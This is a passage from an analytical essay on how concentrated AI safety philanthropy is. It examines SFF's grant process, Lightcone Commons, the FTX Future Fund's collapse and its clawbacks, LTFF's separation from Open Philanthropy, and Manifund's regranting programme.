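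SFF has since changed several of these things, though it's unclear how much it was responding to Mowshowitz. It planned an update that would let recommenders draw any falling curve. A curve could then stay high until $200,000 and drop sharply after that, so nobody would need to pretend that the group could use $400,000. An applicant would still gain by convincing a recommender that it could use more money.

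The separate tracks addressed shared assumptions more directly. SFF also brought Mowshowitz back as a recommender for the 2024 and 2025 rounds. The process has also become more open, with nine of twelve recommenders revealing their names in 2025, up from six of twelve in 2024 and only three in the 2021 round Mowshowitz described.

SFF's grantmaking still involves a small circle of people. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, was a Main Track recommender in 2025, when MIRI received a $1.6 million recommendation. Under the conflict rules Mowshowitz described, Soares couldn't have funded MIRI himself, and almost all of the money came from the Freedom Track. Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that helped develop SFF's software, received a $1.3 million recommendation in the same round. This doesn't show favouritism, and both groups are well known in the field, but unknown applicants compete with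 groups whose staff have helped choose SFF's grants or build its tools.

### Speculation Grants

A round takes six to eight months, too long for a group about to run out of money. SFF also offers Speculation Grants, which are faster. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses "speculators", who each have a budget and can approve requests at any time. They are regrantors, although SFF doesn't use the word. Most groups get their money within a month of approval.

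SFF counts a Speculation Grant towards any amount the recommenders later award the same group, and returns money to the speculators' budgets when it settles the grants in the next round. If the recommenders award less, the group keeps the full Speculation Grant. In 2024, the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab at the Australian National University had a Speculation Grant of $480,000, but the recommenders later recommended only $32,000. The $448,000 difference accounts for more than half of the $0.85 million that SFF paid beyond its recommendations that year.

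Speculators also control entry to the main process. Applicants need a Speculation Grant to be sure that the recommenders will consider their applications, although a recommender can add an application without one. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. That figure covers only applications that reached the recommenders, so it doesn't show how many applicants the speculators turned down.

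So someone from a separate group, the speculators, usually has to like an application before twelve people with varied opinions look at it. Some of the speculators are anonymous, and SFF doesn't assign any of them to particular tracks. If they share the assumptions that worried Mowshowitz, the Fairness Track can't fully correct for that, because many of the applications its members would have liked may never reach them.

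### Many recommenders, one donor

SFF's 2025 round has an effective number of funders of exactly 1 when measured by donors and at most about 10 when measured by recommenders, counting the synthetic mean as one of them. The upper limit applies if the recommenders within each track directed equal amounts, and the number would be lower if the amounts were unequal.

This arrangement helps most with individual recommenders' blind spots. The recommenders change from round to round, so a group that is turned down one year can apply again and be judged by different people.

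The fund's grantmaking process has a mixed effect on grantees' independence. A group doesn't know who next year's recommenders will be, so it gains little by trying to please any particular one. But it knows that Tallinn is the donor, and if it publicly attacked his views on AI, it would have to trust him not to use his control over the process against it.

Tallinn's preferences affect what gets funded. In 2024 SFF held a separate $4.1 million round for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", mechanisms built into AI chips to help people check or limit how the chips are used. Hardware controls are on his list of priorities, and the round's topic was set before any recommender read an application.

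On the other hand, Tallinn seems comfortable funding things that few AI safety donors would. In *Lightcone Commons* (2026), Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure and was a recommender in 2021, gives examples including advocacy for giving rivers legal rights, longevity research, and a group that encourages people to have more children. Habryka called Tallinn's approach very intellectually diverse. Tallinn is a major donor to Habryka's own projects, so Habryka has good reason to be kind, but the grants are public and quite varied.

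The recommenders also don't control all of Tallinn's money, since he gives outside the S-process. Since 2024, an "Initiative Committee" has made further SFF grants without asking for applications, so outside groups have about as little access to these grants as they had to Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute.

SFF has tried to bring in other donors. In 2025 it introduced Matching Pledges, under which Tallinn promises money on condition that a group raises some elsewhere. The matching rate varies. At one to one, he gives a dollar for each dollar the group raises, up to the limit of the pledge. Applicants who agreed to matching had an advantage in the S-process, because the software counted the outside money as part of the grant's effect. Matching Pledges made up $9.7 million, or 28%, of the amount recommended in 2025.

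The effect of matching pledges on funder diversity depends on where the other money comes from. A gift from someone who had never supported AI safety increases diversity. If a regular donor would have given the same amount anyway, the pledge only changes the order in which the group receives its money, and the boost rewards the group for support it already had. One person who had been through the process commented on Habryka's announcement that much of the matching "isn't really counterfactual".

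SFF also publishes a list of grants that its recommenders would have made with a larger budget, *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). The list helps new donors get started by letting them use the recommenders' work without paying for it. But a donor who follows the list adds a new source of money while still relying on the judgment of SFF's recommenders.

For 2026 SFF added three themed rounds, on climate change, animal welfare, and "human self-enhancement and empowerment", which covers technologies that improve people's bodies and minds. It planned to give $2 million to $4 million through each themed round, with separate recommenders, and $14 million to $28 million through the main round. SFF said it wanted to fund a wider variety of organisations and causes, and applicants to the climate and animal rounds don't need to work on AI. The new rounds widen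 the range of causes Tallinn funds without adding any new funders to AI safety. If the themed money would otherwise have gone to the main round, AI safety groups will get less from their second-largest donor.

### Lightcone Commons

In 2026 Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, a platform that uses much the same method but is open to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. Donors can look at the applications and almost all of the evaluations before they commit any money. They can follow one evaluator, several, or none, and can also bring their own. Habryka planned a round every three months.

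Donors and evaluators each list how they would spend their money, in order of priority. If two of them want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose two donors have equal budgets, and one would give a project up to $100,000 while the other would give up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 equally, and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

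The Lightcone Commons website presents this as a solution to the familiar problem of donors wanting to go last so that somebody else pays for the projects they all like. Splitting the cost settles who pays what, but it doesn't get the shared project any more money. In the earlier example, A and B would each pay half of C's grant, and C would still get only $14,700.

Habryka also removed several of SFF's rules. Applicants don't need a Speculation Grant, evaluators don't have to attend meetings or look at every application, and there are no tracks. Matching Pledges get no boost. People with their own budgets can still approve grants immediately. If one of them gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the project wins in the next round goes back into that person's budget. Donors pay a 5% fee, of which 2% goes to the evaluators whose advice they follow.

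This was Habryka's tentative list of donors for the first round:

| Donor | Amount |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10m, if others gave $10m |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5m |
| Anonymous donor | $3m or more |
| Second anonymous donor | $2m or more |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $2m |
| ARM Fund | about $2m |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | about $0.2m |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | about $0.1m |

These amounts add up to $24.3 million and give an effective number of funders of about 4, compared with 1 for SFF. That is a real improvement, though Tallinn and Moskovitz together account for 62% of the money. The estimate of 4 is a little high because it treats the Long-Term Future Fund as fully separate, when some of its money has come from Open Philanthropy. The two anonymous donors are the only clearly new funders, if they hadn't been funding the field already.

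Most of Moskovitz's AI safety money goes through Coefficient Giving, so a group that its staff reject has had little chance of getting any. On the platform, that group can get his money on the advice of completely different people. He planned to contribute $10 million over the first year if the first round went well. That is small compared with what he gives through Coefficient Giving, but it's a way to diversify who chooses the grantees without needing another billionaire donor.

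However, three of the seven evaluators Habryka had confirmed for the first round (Mowshowitz, Soares and Habryka himself) had already been SFF recommenders. An evaluator needs either an invitation from Habryka or a donor who wants to bring them in. His staff also give each application star ratings before the evaluators see it. A commenter asked whether this would let the staff's preferences influence where the money goes. Evaluators can ignore the ratings, but with thousands of applications to consider, they will probably start with the highest-rated ones.

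## 2022: The FTX Future Fund arrives and collapses

For most of 2022, AI safety groups could turn to a third large funder. The FTX Foundation, whose main donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the Future Fund at the end of February, as Blockworks reported in *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M*. The fund's staff planned to give away at least $100 million that year for work on AI, pandemics and other matters affecting humanity's long-term future. *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) said they could in principle spend $1 billion.

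By mid-June the Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to its June 2022 update. About $20 million of this, or 15%, was for AI, less than for either biosecurity or the effective altruism community. McAleese later estimated that the fund's AI safety grants totaled about $32 million from February to August. He excluded grants made after 1 August because he believed the bankruptcy had forced many later recipients to return their money, and he warned that $32 million could be too high if the fund never paid some of the grants. Still, SFF's 2022 rounds gave $18.1 million to all causes, so the Future Fund had probably overtaken it in AI safety funding within about six months.

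### Regrantors, an open call and the staff

The fund chose grants in three ways. Its staff found some projects themselves, anyone could apply to an open call for three weeks, and regrantors received budgets to give away. These were the results by mid-June, with rounded amounts:

| Method | All grants | Total | AI grants | AI total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31m | 60 | $11m |
| Open call | 69 | $27m | 15 | $5m |
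| Staff | 25 | $73m | 1 | $5m |

The regranting programme began with 21 people, with typical budgets of $250,000 to a few million dollars, according to the FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022). In April the fund expanded it to more than 100 regrantors, some with budgets of $100,000, and set aside over $100 million for them. More than 50 other people could recommend grants but had no budgets. Unspent budgets expired after about six months. The fund based regrantors' pay on the quality and volume of their grants, and partly on whether its staff later gave more money to projects the regrantors had started.

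Before paying, the staff checked each recommendation mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest, effects on the community, and fit with the foundation's charitable purpose and tax status. They mostly relied on the regrantor to judge quality, and usually approved a grant within 72 hours. They were less willing to approve grants to groups that effective altruist funders already supported, because they wanted to find new groups.

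Regrantors made most of the fund's AI grants and directed over half of its AI money. Nearly half of their AI total was a single $5 million grant to Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant called Elicit. Many of their other AI grants were small, including more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for university students' summer projects, mostly in AI safety.

The staff liked regranting best. It took less than half as much of their time per dollar as the open call, and they wouldn't otherwise have known about most of the projects. But they thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by value, without deferring much to the regrantors. So regranting seems to have done more to help the fund find projects than to broaden the range of views about what to fund. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June, so far fewer people were choosing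 projects than had been invited to.

The open call was less successful. The fund accepted about 4% of more than 1,700 applicants. The staff had hoped to hear from startup founders outside the field, but most of the applications they liked came from people already working on the fund's topics or from effective altruists. One reader objected that three weeks was too short for someone with a full-time job and no connections to develop a good plan. Another, who followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter, first heard of the fund in mid-April, after the call had closed. The results are therefore weak evidence that outsiders had little to offer.

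The fund had no plans for another open call in the following months, and it kept the list of regrantors private. Publishing their names would probably have brought them a flood of requests, as several commenters pointed out. But someone who didn't know a regrantor now had no obvious way in. The staff weren't completely separate from the field's main funder either, since Nick Beckstead, who led the fund, had previously made grants at Open Philanthropy. (Manifund later tried regranting with much less money.)

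### The collapse in November

In early November 2022, customers tried to withdraw their money from FTX faster than it could pay them. Much of that money had gone to Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November. In an open letter, quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), they said they were "devastated" that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. The FTX group filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

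Some grantees had not received money the fund had promised them. Others had received it but might have to give it back, and a group paid in instalments could face both problems. Open Philanthropy's managing counsel explained in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022) that grantees with a binding agreement might be able to claim the unpaid part as unsecured creditors, meaning creditors with no asset pledged to them as security. She couldn't tell whether any money would be left for them.

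### Why a bankrupt company can take back a gift

When a company goes bankrupt, everything it owns goes into an estate to pay the people it owes. If the company paid some people in full or gave money away shortly before it failed, US law lets the estate reverse some of those payments, which lawyers call a clawback, so that creditors share the losses more fairly.

The most common kind of clawback covers the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, which for FTX began around 11 August 2022. The estate can also go back two years to challenge transfers that it says kept assets away from creditors, even if the recipient did nothing wrong. It doesn't always have to prove bad intent, because it can also reclaim a gift if the company was insolvent at the time and got little of financial value in return. Even excellent research by a grantee doesn't help repay FTX's customers.

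The estate's lawyers also argued that some of the money had never been Bankman-Fried's to give. In a suit over $71 million spent mainly on life sciences, they said the money came from "commingled funds" in FTX and Alameda accounts, according to The Block's *FTX administrators file to recover $71M*.

Grantees got conflicting advice about how worried they should be. Open Philanthropy's counsel thought the estate would probably ask people paid in the last 90 days to return all or part of their money. One commenter had understood from other lawyers that such claims were very unlikely to apply to Future Fund grantees. Both could be right, because the estate could easily demand the money but might still lose in court.

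By May 2024 the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing them, according to a court examiner's report that Open Philanthropy's legal team quoted in *FTX Examiner Report* (2024). The estate's lawyers had listed more than 1,200 charitable donations, started with the largest, and concluded that the smallest weren't worth the cost of pursuing. The $70 million covers donations of every kind, so AI safety groups alone repaid far less.

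The deadline for suing grantees passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* (2025), although local law might allow more time to sue recipients outside the United States. One recipient of a small grant then donated all of it to global health and poverty charities.

FTX's customers recovered more than they had first expected. According to Fortune (2025), the estate found missing assets and sold FTX's stake in Anthropic for more than $880 million, and cryptocurrency prices rose. The Anthropic sale raised over six times what the Future Fund had granted by June 2022. However, customers' repayments were based on prices from the day of the bankruptcy, when a bitcoin was worth about $17,000, compared with $96,000 by February 2025.

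### Emergency money and a higher bar

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but it suddenly had many more projects to consider. Its resources had also shrunk, partly because Meta shares had fallen. It paused most new commitments on AI risk, biosecurity and building the effective altruism community, which it grouped as "longtermist" work. It kept paying existing grants and still considered urgent requests.

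The two donors' fortunes came from different companies, but both fell in the same year. A group that got half its funding from each would have lost one funder just as the other was becoming more selective.

On 16 November Open Philanthropy invited applications from Future Fund grantees, including those who had received money but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. It warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of applications. A reader suggested that Open Philanthropy insure grantees against clawbacks, which might cost little and spare them a lot of worry, but a staff member said the organization didn't expect to do so. Another reader pointed out that insurance can make a lawsuit more likely, because the other side knows somebody can pay.

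Other large donors could add money to this effort or ask Open Philanthropy to forward particular applications to them. Open Philanthropy's staff acknowledged that added money would in effect replace some of its own spending. Forwarding an application gave the applicant a chance at funding from another donor.

Tallinn doubled the budgets of SFF's Speculation Grants. Roughly 20 grantmakers had about $10 million to distribute between them, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source*. But a commenter on *SFF is doubling speculation rapid grant budgets* (2022) understood that the main round's budget wasn't increasing, so SFF was mostly bringing forward money it would have granted later. Recipients also had to be charities or be hosted by one, which made the grants a poor fit for many of the individuals regrantors had supported. Nonlinear,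 a small nonprofit, had announced emergency funding on 13 November, according to the EA Forum's *FTX-collapse-related resources*.

Open Philanthropy had hoped to end its pause within about a month, but the pause lasted until around the end of the year. To set a new minimum standard for grants, its staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants they had made in the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX-linked funders. They also estimated how much they could spend each year if the money had to last 20 to 50 years. With a 5% return after inflation, a fund can spend about 8% of its starting capital each year for 20 years, or about 5.5% for 50 years.

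They then sorted the grants into tiers and decided which ones they could afford. According to Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023), only about 40% of its own grants, by value, would have cleared the new bar outright. Another 30% would have qualified under certain conditions, such as needing little time to investigate. Open Philanthropy still expected its total longtermist spending to stay level or grow, because many more good projects now lacked other funding.

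Open Philanthropy didn't publish the ranking. A commenter from Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities, said that uncertainty about the bar made it more hesitant to start groups that would need Open Philanthropy's longtermist funding. There were so few alternatives after the collapse that one funder's unclear standard could lead people to drop a project before applying.

### When a new donor leaves groups worse off

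Ville and Jona (2023), reviewing the wider effective altruism funding landscape, estimated that funding fell several hundred million dollars a year short of what people had expected. Missing out on hoped-for money does little damage to a group unless the group has already spent it.

Suppose a group gets $800,000 a year from one funder and $200,000 from another. Its effective number of funders is about 1.5. A new donor then promises $1 million a year, so the shares become 40%, 10% and 50%, and the effective number rises to 2.4.

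The donor pays $500,000 over six months and goes bankrupt. If the group has saved the money, it can return all of it and carry on as before. But if it has doubled its staff, it now spends about $83,000 a month more than it receives. Its loss is

loss = extra monthly cost × months needed to shrink + spent money that the estate reclaims

If the group takes three months to shrink, the first part is $250,000. If the estate also reclaims the $500,000, the total is $750,000, or nine months of the original budget. The effective number of funders falls back to 1.5 whether the group saved or spent the money.

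The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, was in a relatively safe position because it had not spent most of the $1.25 million it had received, and other supporters were willing to fill the gap. ARC said in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors and that it intended to return the full amount.

Lightcone Infrastructure was in a much worse position. It had received about $4 million, all of it in 2022, according to Habryka, and had spent almost everything on its programmes by the time FTX collapsed. It ran out of money in early 2023 and was in the red until around the third quarter. Open Philanthropy declined to fund a settlement with the FTX estate. Lightcone offered the estate a large part of its remaining assets, but the estate refused and later demanded $5 million, as Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on 'right-wing'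 conference venue* reported.

Other groups repaid everything they had received from FTX. The US branch of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed CEA, agreed to pay $22.5 million, equal to all the FTX money it had received in 2022, according to a discussion in *Habryka's Quick takes*. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative announced in *BERI returns all FTX funds* that it had returned its money after settlement talks. Stanford returned about $5.5 million, which it had received largely for pandemic work, according to Fortune (2023).

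The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, received $6.5 million from FTX between May and September 2022, according to crypto.news' *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety*. In October 2023, FTX's bankruptcy estate asked the court for permission to subpoena the center, alleging that it had not answered requests to account for the money. After losing FTX as a donor, the center found other support, including $4 million in April 2023 from Open Philanthropy, the field's dominant donor.

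Individuals had less to fall back on. A doctoral student had to drop out of Cambridge when his FTX funding fell through, according to the Longterm Wiki's summary of PYMNTS's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding*. Some short projects were unaffected because they ended before November. The ML Safety Scholars Program, for example, had up to $490,000 from a regrantor to teach as many as 100 students over nine weeks that summer.

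## 2023 to 2024: Small funds and regrantors

After the Future Fund collapsed, individuals and new projects had few sources of small, quick grants. At least five new grantmakers started in 2023, all much smaller than the Future Fund.

| Grantmaker | Started | Money | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightspeed Grants | June 2023 | $5m budget, $9.6m granted | Mainly Jaan Tallinn |
| Manifund's regranting programme | Mid-2023 | About $2m for the first round | An anonymous donor ($1.5m) and some existing funders |
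| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | September 2023 | More than $30m raised to date | Several unnamed donors |
| AI Safety Fund | Late 2023 | More than $10m | Four AI companies, three foundations and Tallinn |
| AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund | December 2023 | Not stated | Donations from the public |

Lightspeed Grants was mostly another channel for distributing Tallinn's money. Lightcone Infrastructure ran it using the S-process, and Habryka called it "a kind of spinoff" of SFF. He wanted different ways of distributing Tallinn's money to compete with one another. Lightspeed said an application should take one or two hours and that applicants would hear back within 60 days, or 14 if they asked for a faster decision. None of its evaluators served in the SFF rounds just before and after it. Groups that SFF had turned down could therefore be considered by different evaluators, but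 those evaluators were still distributing the same donor's money.

Of the small funds and regrantors, AISTOF is the most likely to have brought new money into AI safety. JueYan Zhang, who had worked in finance for a decade in order to give away his earnings, has run it since September 2023, according to Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang*. It pools money from several donors and has no open application form. An unfinished profile by Manifold Markets (2025) described the donors as people who give between $100,000 and $10 million a year. The fund has raised more than $30 million and made more than 150 grants, according to Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*. Some of the donors may have supported AI safety before, so the money may not all be new. The judgment behind the grants is not entirely new either, since Zhang is also one of SFF's speculators.

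Even if AISTOF raised $10 million a year, all from new donors, the effective number of funders in 2023 would have risen from 2.1 to at most about 2.7.

The AI Safety Fund also brought in new money, most visibly from industry. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the McGovern and Packard foundations, Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn as supporters. The fund pays for independent research on the most capable models, including those its corporate supporters build. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that 11 grantees shared more than $5 million.

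The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) (2023) grew out of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and at first had much the same staff. It was devoted to AI alone, whereas LTFF could also support work on pandemics and other risks. The narrower focus may have attracted donors who would not have given to LTFF, but applicants did not get a very different set of evaluators.

Nonlinear had offered emergency money after the FTX collapse. Its Nonlinear Network let applicants send one application to several funders. A shared application helps people reach donors they have never heard of and lets donors see projects that their own contacts would have missed, though it does not itself add money.

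### Separating LTFF from Open Philanthropy

LTFF shared staff with Open Philanthropy, though it already looked like an independent funder. Its chair, Asya Bergal, worked at Open Philanthropy, as did Max Daniel, who chaired the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund for building the effective altruism community. Claire Zabel supervised both of them there and sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds, which ran the two funds. Open Philanthropy also paid EA Funds' entire operations budget of about $700,000 a year.

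The head of EA Funds described these ties in a 2023 post on CEA's forum. He pointed out that most of LTFF's money had come from other sources and that Open Philanthropy had attached few restrictions to its grants. But some fund managers had wanted to give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than he or Open Philanthropy's own grantmaker thought necessary.

The two organisations agreed to separate. Both chairs would step down, and Open Philanthropy would replace its fixed grant with a matching offer. For six months it would give $2 for every $1 that other donors gave, up to $3.5 million for each fund. It would not match money from anyone who gave the two funds more than $5 million a year or seemed to give the wider field more than $20 million a year. Zabel said that matching these gifts might make the funds more dependent on the existing major donors.

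While the match lasted, though, Open Philanthropy provided two of every three matched dollars, compared with about 40% of LTFF's funding in 2022. The match could reduce LTFF's dependence on Open Philanthropy only if the new donors kept giving after it ended.

EA Funds also miscalculated the fundraising target. It thought LTFF could use $6 million over the six months. It expected $720,000 in donations, which the match would turn into $2.16 million, and calculated that another $1.27 million in donations would close the gap. But matching those donations would have required almost $4 million from Open Philanthropy, which was above its ceiling, so LTFF needed about $1.78 million beyond the expected $720,000.

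Donors had filled LTFF's match by 21 December 2023, which took at least $1.75 million in donations. The EA Infrastructure Fund had used only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million match by then. After May 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to EA Funds totalling $5.03 million, for operating costs and both funds' grantmaking. It didn't say whether these grants included the matching money.

EA Funds (2023) said the more stable funding from the match would give it time to look for large individual and institutional donors. But in 2026 EA Funds admitted that its fundraising had been too limited and that some applicants had waited too long for decisions. LTFF had also gone a long time without publishing a report on its grants.

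LTFF struggled partly because applications grew much faster than the time its staff had available. It received 211 applications in 2020 and 878 in the year to March 2023, according to its outgoing chair's *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*. Kagan, a former LTFF manager, wrote that the managers had very little time and not much training or support, so they relied on personal networks and other people's impressions, which favoured applicants they already knew. She thought the fund should hire people with more time even if they had less expertise.

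EA Funds began looking for full-time leaders for LTFF in 2026, then decided to close it. By then LTFF had made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million. Its replacement launched on 11 August, according to *Transformative AI Fund* (Etherington, 2026). The new fund has a full-time head and started with about $1 million.

In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the departing lead manager said he and his colleagues had other valuable work to do, and that several other funders now made the kinds of grants that LTFF had once been nearly alone in making. LTFF had become somewhat more independent of its largest donor, but he also described friction with CEA, which houses EA Funds. Some of his favourite grants, such as those to individuals and for-profit companies, created legal or reputational risks for CEA, and over time he began to limit which grants he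 would consider.

LTFF's managers kept control of up to three quarters of the remaining money, about $2.8 million, and planned to distribute most of it through Lightcone Commons. Habryka was an LTFF manager and the head of that platform, so Lightcone waived its fees to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter replied that a bigger problem than fees was that, in such a small field, the people choosing the grants would inevitably be friends or former colleagues of some recipients.

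Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* shows how a fund can lose its reputation when its staff changes. The organisation, which advises donors, decided in 2023 to rely on LTFF for its recommendations but didn't extend that decision to the new fund.

### Why use regrantors?

Manifund began as the charitable arm of Manifold Markets, a prediction market company, and took up regranting after FTX's programme ended. It launched with 14 regrantors, with budgets of $50,000 to $400,000. According to posts by Manifund's staff on CEA's forum, an anonymous donor nominated the regrantors with the largest budgets, and the staff chose those with $50,000.

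Manifund also sought money from the field's existing funders. Sempere (2023) reproduces its application to Open Philanthropy, in which Manifund offered to help "decentralize funding to other decisionmakers". That summer Chen asked Lightspeed for money so that Manifund could choose more unusual regrantors, including people with no connection to effective altruism. Either grant would have let more people choose projects without adding a donor.

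Regrantors can use private knowledge that a foundation would struggle to get. They can also move quickly, because no committee has to meet. Manifund has sometimes paid a grantee less than a week after a regrantor recommended the grant. Regrantors can also approach people who haven't thought of applying. In 2023 Joel Becker gave $7,200 to Rob Long, an expert on whether AI systems could be conscious, to pay for five weeks of research when Long would otherwise have been applying for jobs. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million.

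Manifund also argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. Suppose a foundation funds its best projects first, and the good done by each dollar falls steadily from 10 units at the start of its budget to 4 at the end, for an average of 7. A regrantor whose best project does 6 units of good per dollar is below that average, but the next dollar would still do more good with the regrantor than with the foundation.

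This works only if the foundation has missed the regrantor's project. If the foundation had seen the project and agreed about its value, it would have funded it before the projects worth 4. The advantage also shrinks as the regrantor's budget grows, because regrantors run out of good ideas too. So the argument is much stronger for giving modest budgets to many people who know different parts of the field than for giving $400,000 to someone whose contacts the main funders already share.

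### What can go wrong

Manifund checked that its first grants were legitimate, legal and consistent with its mission, but mostly left regrantors to judge their quality. It publishes the grants and the reasons for them, so outsiders can object, though usually after the regrantor has decided.

Early in the programme, one commenter objected to Chen's wife being a regrantor. She was building the website, and had a $50,000 budget and no experience of making grants. She agreed that nobody would have hired her as a grantmaker elsewhere. Chen said they both needed to use the site as regrantors to improve it, and that they had told the main donor. Other commenters thought a much smaller budget would have been enough for testing.

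The first regrantors also came mostly from the San Francisco Bay Area. Manifund's staff acknowledged this and asked for candidates from elsewhere. One commenter wanted more regrantors from Africa, Asia and Latin America, as well as some who were sceptical of the field's usual assumptions. A regrantor living in Latin America replied that his location had basically no effect on what he funded. His reply suggests that choosing regrantors from other countries wouldn't achieve much if they knew the same people as the existing ones.

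Regrantors also have limited time. The first ones were volunteers, and by 2025 Manifund said regrantors would ideally spend at least five hours a month on the work. Its 13 regrantors gave away $2 million that year, an average of about $154,000 each. At five hours a month, that average comes to more than $2,500 per hour of work.

LTFF's departing lead manager saw an advantage in part-time grantmaking because he thought full-time grantmakers spent too little time in contact with the work they funded and rarely knew it well enough to back an unfashionable idea. Kagan, who had seen part-time grantmaking from the inside, thought the lack of time made funding more insular. Both effects are plausible, but neither offered a comparison of grants made by full-time and part-time staff.

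In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson reviewed some of Manifund's own grants and was unusually open about the less successful ones. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, spent $250,000 of his regranting budget on the center's new publication, which he went on to edit. Richardson thought this was a reasonable use of money but a poor use of regranting, since the center's supporters could donate to it directly. Hendrycks disputed the choice of example, partly because the publication was only a couple of weeks old.

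Another $200,000 went to a project at Epoch AI, a research group that already had substantial funding from Open Philanthropy and SFF. The proposal was mostly confidential, so other funders learned little from the grant. Chen noticed that the weaker examples tended to be large grants from one very busy regrantor to an established group.

Richardson's third example of a weak grant looks better if the aim is to diversify funding. Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French group that assesses AI companies' risk management. Richardson worried that SaferAI was growing too fast for its inexperienced leaders. But Gleave pointed out that it couldn't take money from Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder. A grant like that does more to reduce concentration than a small top-up for a group Open Philanthropy already supports.

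Regrantors, like other donors, sometimes waited for one another to give. Chen recalled that several regrantors weren't sure whose budget the money for Timaeus and Apollo Research, two new research groups, should come from, even though they thought both were obviously good.

### Did one grant repay the whole programme?

By 2026 Manifund's regranting programme had cost $5.2 million. Manifund highlighted six successes, which together received about $741,000, or 14% of the programme's budget. One was ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology that had been running on $35,000 a year before Manifund became its first outside funder. Another was Neuronpedia, which received $2,500 and later built tools that Anthropic and Google DeepMind use to study the insides of their models.

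Timaeus is the most important of them. It studies how structure develops inside neural networks as they train. Four regrantors gave it $143,000 in 2023, its first research funding. Evan Hubinger gave the most. He had mentored its founder, Jesse Hoogland, and so knew more about him than an ordinary funder would. In June 2026 Timaeus merged into a new organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

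Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats the early grant as if it were an investment in a startup. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. Manifund credits it with 20% of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million, because others also founded the new organisation. The return is then

$32,000,000 / $599,700 ≈ 53

and the original $143,000 becomes about $7.6 million, which is more than the $5.2 million that Manifund spent on all its regrants.

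The answer depends heavily on the assumption that Timaeus deserves 20% of the credit for Resolution. Manifund considers this conservative, since about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. If Timaeus deserves less than about 14%, the grant no longer repays the programme.

The calculation also leaves out dilution. When a startup sells new shares, its earlier investors own a smaller fraction of it. Manifund assumes that donors "buy" the same fraction of Timaeus each year, but it doesn't reduce the first donors' stake when later donors buy theirs. If *f* is the fraction sold each year, the three later rounds in 2024, 2025 and 2026 would leave the early grant worth

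$7.6 million × (1 − *f*)³

At 20% a year, that comes to $3.9 million, less than the programme's cost. The grant repays the programme only if each year's donors bought less than about 12% of Timaeus. Nobody bought any of Timaeus, so *f* has no correct value, but the comparison with startups looks much less favourable once donors are treated as buying shares, as startup investors do.

It is also hard to learn much from a success chosen in hindsight. Manifund chose this example after Timaeus's successor had won the largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving had ever made. It does count the cost of all its other grants, so it isn't hiding the failures, but one such success could reflect excellent judgment, luck or both. A better test would be to list every early regrant, choose the measure of success beforehand, and compare the results with those of similar projects that regrantors turned down.

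Later funding shows that a funder expected more of the research to be useful, but it also doesn't measure how useful the research was. Richardson gives some direct evidence about the work, including several papers and support for the idea that networks develop in distinct phases, but Manifund's 53-fold return doesn't depend on any of that evidence.

The later funder here was Coefficient Giving, which is awkward for a programme meant to decentralise funding. Regrantors score best under this measure when they find projects that the dominant funder later supports. If a regrantor funded excellent work that Coefficient Giving would never support, the measured return could be zero. So the calculation may show that regrantors are good at finding projects for larger funders, but it can't show that they add independent judgment.

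Finally, Timaeus might have done nearly as well without Manifund. SFF gave it $455,000 later in 2023, and Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have got its other funding anyway. Hoogland said Manifund's money let the team start months earlier, and he was fairly sure that the regrantors' public support had helped Timaeus get the SFF grant. As a grateful recipient he isn't neutral, but he was in a good position to know. A few months' head start and some help with fundraising seem well worth $143,000, even if worth much less than $7.6 million.

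### Asking regrantors to bring their own money

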